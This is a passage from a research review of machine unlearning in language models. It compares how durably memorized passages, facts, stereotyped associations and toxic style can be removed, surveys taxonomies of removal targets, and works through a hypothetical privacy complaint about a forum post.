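Some facts may be harder to remove than others because the model connects them with more of what it knows. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with prompts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They built a network of the names that appear together in the source texts and gave each prompt $x$ an entanglement score:

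$$D(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\cdot 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

The sum runs over the names in the prompt, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the distance in the network from name $n$ to the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions many well-connected names scores high.

In four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, facts with higher connectedness scores were recalled better before unlearning, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a method that trained the model to give generic continuations, the correlation stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, and the most connected facts leaked most. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retained text, the correlation became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, and the most connected facts leaked least.

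Shah and colleagues suggest that generic continuations hide a fact without disrupting how the model retrieves it. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes weights that connected facts share, so it damages those facts most. When the researchers rewrote prompts to raise their scores without changing the question, recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 after generic continuations and fell from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent.

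This supports a causal effect of the prompt more clearly than one of how the model stores the fact, because raising the score means naming more people or things, which can also give the model hints. The study tested whether prompts could draw out the connected facts, not whether further training would recover them, so it does not show that gradient ascent erased them. After gradient ascent, high-scoring prompts were also more likely to produce invented answers, and an invented employer for Velling could be as harmful as the real one.

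### Copying the behavior into new weights

If a model's old weights help it relearn removed content, one solution is to discard them. After their experiment with matched outputs, Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual and arithmetic models. They then trained a new model with random initial weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. The new model kept the wanted abilities but relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the unlearned model. In some cases it was almost as slow as a model that had never had the ability.

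The likely reason is that the new model learns only what the unlearned model's outputs show. If those outputs show no knowledge of Korean, the new model cannot learn it from them, whereas fine-tuning leaves the original model's mechanisms for Korean in place. Durability also depends on how well the initial unlearning works. RMU had worked less well on arithmetic, and the removal was also less durable in the model distilled from it.

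Distillation costs far more than fine-tuning because it means training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that only partly damages the old weights before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha=0$ the weights stay unchanged, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ the model starts from scratch. More damage to the weights slowed relearning but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on filtered data and needed 60–80% as much computation.

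In tests on removing dangerous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, the lower-compute version also slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% of the size of the original training data. The large effect on Korean and multiplication may also not carry over to a fact such as one person's employer, because both are broad skills. Distillation could even preserve a stereotype that unlearning had balanced only on benchmark sentences, because the new model would learn it from any ordinary text that still showed it.

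### Where durability is unmeasured

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts and skills. Klochkov's result is the most direct evidence on passages, but the experiment used unrelated instructions and does not show how quickly the model would relearn the articles compared with one that had never seen them. Researchers could make that comparison for passages by inserting invented texts into one model's training data and leaving them out of another's.

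No published relearning test appears to cover stereotyped associations. Such a test would have to measure whether the stereotype score moves away from 50 again after ordinary training, and how fast it moves when the training text contains stereotypes. It would also need a comparison model that learned the language without the association, which filtering the training text can hardly produce for an association like the one between nurses and women. With an invented group, like the country in BiasGym, researchers could train one model with the stereotype and one without.

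Toxic style, in the sense of insulting wording, has not been tested in this way either. RepSelect's animal dataset consists of harmful advice, much of which is politely worded. The GPT-2 experiment brought abuse back after DPO by changing the toxic neurons directly, so it did not measure how much ordinary training it would take to bring the abuse back, or whether a model that had never been abusive would learn it just as fast.

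## Choosing an intervention by the kind of content

A developer who receives a complaint about the Velling post has to choose a method, although no experiment has compared methods on all four targets. Several papers divide removal requests into types, which could help the developer choose. But the divisions serve different purposes, and two of the papers use "unlearning" in opposite senses.

### How published taxonomies divide the targets

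*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2025) surveys unlearning methods for models that produce text, images or sound, and sorts their targets into five types. An *instance* is one or a few samples, such as a private sentence. An *identity* is a person in every form the model can produce, from a name to a voice. A *concept or style* is an open category, such as toxic content or an artist's style. An *association* is a relation between two things, and removing it should leave the model's knowledge of both things intact. A *behavior* is a way of responding to certain inputs, such as following harmful instructions.

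Feng and colleagues want to make unlearning results comparable. For each target, a developer should specify which prompts might bring it out, which nearby content has to stay, and a criterion $h(x,y)$ that scores from 0 to 1 whether the output $y$ to a prompt $x$ contains the target. The remaining risk is the average

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\,[h(x,y)],$$

where $Q$ is the model after unlearning. This suits Velling's employer, since $h$ can simply be 1 whenever the output names Harrow Lake as her workplace. It doesn't suit the link between nurses and women, which no criterion that looks at one output at a time can detect. A risk of zero would mean that the model never calls a nurse "she". The survey is also unsure where stereotypes belong. It puts them with concepts and styles in one place, but puts biased responses with behaviors in another.

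Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define two goals for removal. *Untraining* aims for the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set, $S$. *Unlearning* aims for the model that would have resulted from training without $S^{\text{full}}$, the set of all training examples that show the same concept or behavior. The paper cites experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

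To describe what untraining does, they use the influence of one training example $i$ on the model's answer to another example $j$:

$$I(i\to j)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j].$$

$A(D)$ is the result of training on the data $D$, and $f(x_j)=y_j$ means the model gives the answer in the data. When $i$ and $j$ are the same example, the formula measures memorization. By this measure, one copy of the Velling post has almost no influence on itself, because the model also trains on several hundred other copies. Untraining that copy should therefore leave the model unchanged. Together, the copies have a large influence on whether the model reproduces their wording, but probably almost none on which pronoun it puts after "nurse".

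Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset. Their main concern is what a developer can truthfully claim. They sort all other work by its aim: making certain outputs less likely, scrambling internal representations, editing facts, training refusals, or controlling the system from outside while it runs. Their definition of deletion covers abilities as well as texts. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions that the developer had no right to use, and the model got better at mathematics in general. Unlearning those solutions must also remove the improvement, unless a model trained without them would have it too.

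Yoon and colleagues therefore use "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". They also disagree about more than terminology. Triantafillou and colleagues think that a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$ provides a definite goal for removing a behavior, while Yoon and colleagues treat such goals as matters of policy. Bogen and colleagues divide content into three kinds to show lawyers and policymakers what removal can reach. *Observed information* appears literally in the training data, *latent information* can be derived from it, and *higher-order concepts* combine both into something more abstract, such as toxicity.

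The table applies these definitions to the Velling post.

| Target | Feng and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Bogen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Instance | Untraining | Unlearning | Observed |
| Employer | Association | Untraining for the post, unlearning for every source of the fact | Unlearning for the post, otherwise suppression or editing | Observed or latent |
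| Nurses and women | Concept or behavior | Unlearning, if $S^{\text{full}}$ exists | Alignment | Higher-order |
| Abusive wording | Concept or style | Unlearning, if $S^{\text{full}}$ exists | Alignment | Higher-order |

The condition in the last two rows matters. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, that a model learns from so many examples that no subset is the natural one to leave out. The link between nurses and women seems closer to those abilities than to a dangerous recipe, because a model could learn it from any ordinary text about nurses. Yoon and colleagues therefore have the better argument about stereotypes, and somebody has to decide what the model should do.

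### Five questions before choosing a method

None of these taxonomies is a procedure for choosing a method, but together they suggest what to ask.

1. What must no longer happen? A copyright complaint in the United States concerns the wording, since copyright there protects expression and not facts or ideas, as Bogen and colleagues explain. A privacy complaint may concern the fact in any wording. A duty to delete data may concern the training set or the weights, whatever the model outputs. A complaint about sexism or abuse concerns a tendency.

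2. Who can change the weights? A company that uses a model through another company's interface can control only prompts, retrieved documents and outputs. Feng and colleagues argue that it should not claim to have removed anything from the model unless attempts at recovery fail. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without such controls. Filters also have a cost of their own, because a system must recognize what it blocks. A filter for Velling's employer would probably need a record of where she works.

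3. What should replace the content? If nobody decides this, the model may invent something. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Asked about a forgotten author's writing process, two of its models described personal experience, research and introspection, which was plausible and wrong. The explanation offered is that steering moves the model away from the answer but leaves the subject and the question intact, so the model fills the gap. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may also make things up. A developer who wants "I don't know" has to train for it, and this is a different aim from deletion.

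4. What must stay? Feng and colleagues recommend testing content close to the target separately, because a general benchmark can hide local damage. *ConceptGuard* (2026) tested whether models could lose harmful uses of a concept and keep benign ones. None of the unlearning methods improved this separation. Ordinary safety fine-tuning separated the two better than any of them, with scores of 0.34 and 0.43, though it was less helpful on benign requests than two of the unlearning methods, perhaps because it refused too often. The results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

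5. How will the developer measure success? The measure has to match the answer to question 1. A *membership inference* test, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, can help to check deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it is the wrong test for a dangerous behavior, because a model may show no trace of the listed examples and still behave as they do. If retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest a stated substitute for the retrained model, such as the last checkpoint before the data entered training. A developer who wants good refusals needs a separate score for them, like the one in *Replay What Matters* (2026) for whether refusals sound natural and fluent.

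Depending on the answers, a simple measure may be enough. If the only complaint is that a hosted chatbot prints the Velling post, a filter for that wording may solve the problem. *SoK* describes suppression as the pragmatic option because erasure is hard to guarantee and may require changing all of a model's parameters.

### Steps before training

Developers who can still change the training data have options that are not available later. *Deduplication*, the removal of repeated text, mostly helps against memorized passages. The Hubble experiment by Wei and colleagues is good evidence that fewer copies cause less memorization, although it did not test a deduplication tool. A tool that removes only identical pages would not be enough, because models can also memorize a passage from partly overlapping texts, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). For example, if other sites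 reposted the Velling post with different signatures, the tool might keep every version.

Deduplication may do much less to stop a model from learning facts. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, list the facts of each on a sheet, and turn each sheet into documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on data that was 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Llama-3.1-8B memorized most of the fact sheets, but training on them improved its answers to multiple-choice questions less than training on the varied documents did.

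The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the model saw each sheet more often. But it suggests that cutting several hundred copies of the Velling post to one could still leave the fact well supported if a newspaper and a hospital newsletter also mention her job.

To keep a fact out of a model, developers have to filter every document that states it. In the DUSK experiment, leaving out one document kept a model from learning the facts found only there, but not those that other documents repeated. Documents that only imply the fact are harder to find. For example, the newsletter might say that Velling shares a ward with a colleague whose employer the model knows. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) discusses earlier work on facts that a model can infer from other facts it has kept. The paper itself studies a similar problem for passages, where text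 outside the target passage can help the model continue that passage word for word.

Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger training set, since the larger the set, the less well a model memorizes a password that appears in it once. They also suggest placing sensitive text early in training, because their models could forget it if they did not see it again. This finding supports Eichin and colleagues' idea that repetition repairs a memory that other documents keep damaging. However, a developer who knows which texts are sensitive could usually leave them out. Early placement makes more sense for texts that are useful for learning the language but contain details the model should not keep.

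For stereotypes, the obvious step is to *balance* the training data by adding or rewriting text until a trait appears equally often with each group. If 88 of 100 sentences about nurses referred to women and the rest to men, adding 76 sentences about male nurses would balance them. That is easy for one occupation, but a developer would have to repeat it for every trait, group and language. The bias experiments described earlier all changed models that were already trained, so we can only infer from them that balancing the original training data would help.

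Filtering abusive text out of the training data reduces toxicity, but in a 1-billion-parameter model it also made the remaining toxicity harder to remove. Preference training, which comes after the main training, is therefore the earliest step against toxic style with strong evidence.

### First choices for each kind

In the table below, E marks a choice based on at least one experiment with that kind of content, and I marks an inference. Nobody has compared all the options in any row, so a choice marked E may not be the best one available. Most of the experiments used open models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

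| Kind | Earliest useful step | Later methods | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Deduplication (E for fewer copies, I for near copies) | Filter for the exact wording (I); unlearning on the passage (E) | Continuation from several starting points (E) | A changed prompt brings the text back (E) |
| Fact | Filtering every document that states it (E, in fine-tuning) | Editing the lookup step, or filtering out the shared part of the weight update (E) | Several question formats, then relearning from other facts (E) | The answer returns in another format or after more training (E) |
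| Stereotyped association | Balancing (I) | Training toward equal probabilities, with a stopping rule (E) | Paired sentences, a check on language quality, and open questions (E) | The preference reverses (E) |
| Toxic style | Preference training (E) | Removing a toxic subspace, or steering (E) | Hostile and harmless prompts (E); human readers for polite contempt (I) | Abuse returns when toxic neurons become active again (E); polite contempt passes (I) |

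The table omits two alternatives because they are too broad for most requests. The curvature edit suppresses recitation in general, so it suits a developer who wants no recitation. Suppressing a person's entity neuron may be an option when the goal is to remove everything about that person from the model.

Feng and colleagues also match types of target with methods, based on judgment rather than experiment. For associations, their first choice is to control prompts, retrieved documents and outputs. This suits a system that looks up documents before it answers, but if Velling's employer is in the model's weights, blocking a document will not stop the model from naming it. Their advice for stereotypes depends on whether a stereotype is labeled a concept or a behavior. They favor changing the training objective or editing a located component for a concept, and preference training or outside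 controls for a behavior. The model is the same in both cases, so the label is a weak basis for choosing a method.

### The Velling post, target by target

Suppose that Velling complains to a developer who is about to release the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Outside filters are no use here, because anyone could run the model without them. Feng and colleagues would call her complaint a composite request and split it into parts with separate risks $R_1,\dots,R_K$. They suggest judging the result either by a weighted average or by the worst part:

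$$R=\max_{k} R_k.$$

For a privacy complaint, the highest leak rate is a better measure than the average. If the model recites the complainant's post in 1% of tests and names her employer in 41%, the 21% average makes the result look better than it is for her.

To remove the passage, the developer should put every version of the post in the forget set, but leave out the forum's legal notice underneath, which is harmless and appears on thousands of other pages. The retain set should include other forum posts and some texts that users want quoted. The model can produce almost anything in place of the passage except a near copy. The developer should test with prompts that start and end at different points, including one that begins at the second sentence. That sentence doesn't contain Velling's name or her employer, so the model could still reproduce it after both have been successfully removed.

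*The employer.* The developer first has to ask whether Velling objects to the post or to the fact itself. If she objects only to the post, the model may keep what it learned from other sources, but if she objects to the fact, the forget set has to cover it in many wordings. Replacing her employer with a wrong hospital could send someone looking for her to the wrong place, or harm another nurse with a similar name. If Velling has changed jobs, correcting the answer would be the worst choice, since it would put her current employer into the model. The final test is the relearning test with other nurses' workplaces.

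Velling's complaint does not give the developer a forget set for the assumption that nurses are women. The developer needs paired sentences about many occupations, a definition of balance, and a rule for stopping when the model reaches it. Because this work affects every user, it makes more sense as part of general development than as a response to one complaint.

The abuse also calls for a general measure, most likely preference training on many topics, with moderation tasks in the retain set. Because the weights will be public, the developer should check how much further training it takes to bring the abuse back.

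### Hard cases

In most countries, most nurses are women. A model should be able to state that, so the statistic belongs in the retain set even when the developer wants to change which pronoun the model uses for a nurse of unknown sex. In the GPT-2 example, "she" had 88% of the combined probability of "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that", which would match the workforce in a country where 88% of nurses are women. Whether this counts as bias depends on the task. The same split may be right for estimating how many uniforms of each cut to order and wrong for writing a reference letter. The scheme can separate the statistic from the default pronoun, but it doesn't determine which default is right. There is little evidence on whether debiasing damages a model's knowledge of such statistics, because the experiments mostly checked general knowledge and language quality.

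*An author's recognizable style*, like toxic style, can appear in text on any topic, but it often has a specific trigger, the author's name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call it *stylistic memorization* when a model reproduces the surface form of training text with different content. Removing the author's books from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model that was trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw him, apparently because he appeared in people's personal photographs. A language model could similarly learn an author's style from reviews, parodies and fan fiction.

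The easiest way to stop a model from imitating an author's style is to refuse requests that name the author, but a user could describe the style instead. A stronger intervention would have to leave the styles of similar authors intact. US copyright does not protect ideas, so a general manner of writing is probably a weaker legal ground for removal than a close resemblance to a particular text.

A *memorized insult* could belong in either of two rows of the table until the developer tests it. If the model calls Velling a lying, useless idiot, the developer can repeat the same prompts with a hundred invented names. If the model insults the invented people just as often, the problem is a general tendency. If it insults only Velling, and in the words of the post, it is reciting. The model may also have learned from the post that Velling is dishonest, and say so politely when an employer asks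 about her. Neither toxicity tests nor recitation tests would catch this false fact, which needs the methods in the row for facts.

A *stereotype stated as fact* also needs two measures. If a model claims that nurses cannot keep secrets, the developer can edit that claim like any other false statement, but the edit may not change how likely the model is to make a nurse the gossip in a story. Balancing the probabilities in stories may also leave the explicit claim in place, so the developer has to test both. Feng and colleagues describe a similar choice for false statements in general. If the developer only blocks the claim, the model may refuse reasonable questions about nurses, but with only a correction, the old claim may return when the model reasons in several steps.

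The Velling post shows a limit of editing. "A nurse should know when to keep her mouth shut" is a demand, like some of the stereotypes in WarBias, so what the model should say about it is a policy choice.

### Kinds or points on a scale

On the rival view, passages, facts, stereotypes and styles differ only by degree, in how many inputs and documents share them. Bogen and colleagues come close to this view. They describe a spectrum of complexity from simple deductions to abstract concepts, and call their own line between latent information and higher-order concepts somewhat arbitrary. The influence formula also measures something that varies by degree, because an example can affect only itself, a few neighbors or a whole category.

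In experiments, the curvature edit damaged rare facts much more than common ones, so frequency mattered even within one kind of content. A 2024 study, which *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites, found that even recitation depends partly on general language ability.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to separate facts from style directly and could not. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of their invented events, then tested it on all of them. Accuracy also rose on questions about events it had never seen, though slightly less than on questions about the events in its training documents. The researchers had excluded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents, so ordinary guessing probably doesn't explain the improvement. The model may have learned what kinds of names and outcomes GPT-4o tends to invent, or the events may have overlapped more than intended. Either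 way, part of what looked like factual recall came from familiarity with a type of text.

In an unlearning test, if accuracy falls on the facts targeted for removal, the model may still have the facts but have lost some familiarity with the style of the documents. A tester can check this by adding questions in the same style about events that were not in the training data. If accuracy on those questions falls by the same amount, the method has probably removed style more than facts.

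On the continuum view, a developer would measure how widely a target is shared before choosing a method, instead of starting with a label. The developer could, for example, unlearn half of the forget set and measure how far the effect spreads to the other half and to neighboring content. If it did not reach the other half, the forget set would need to be complete. If it reached the other half but not the neighbors, a sample might be enough. If it reached the neighbors too, the developer would need a much larger retain set or a more selective method. A famous fact might then get the method the table lists for tendencies, and a rare slur the method for stored items.

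Using the scale would help developers choose the forget set and the method, because the labels are only rough guides to how the model stores something. It would help less with choosing the goal. A stereotype about a small group and an obscure fact could be equally rare in the training data, but the developer wants the fact to have a low probability and the stereotype to be as probable as its opposite. A court also couldn't use the scale to determine whether the model had copied an author's expression or only the facts.

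To test how much the labels add, researchers could measure the spread for several hundred passages, facts, stereotypes and insults in one model, apply the same few methods to all of them, and check whether the spread or the label better predicts which method works. If the label did not improve predictions based on the spread, the rows of the table would be useful for setting goals and tests but not for choosing methods.
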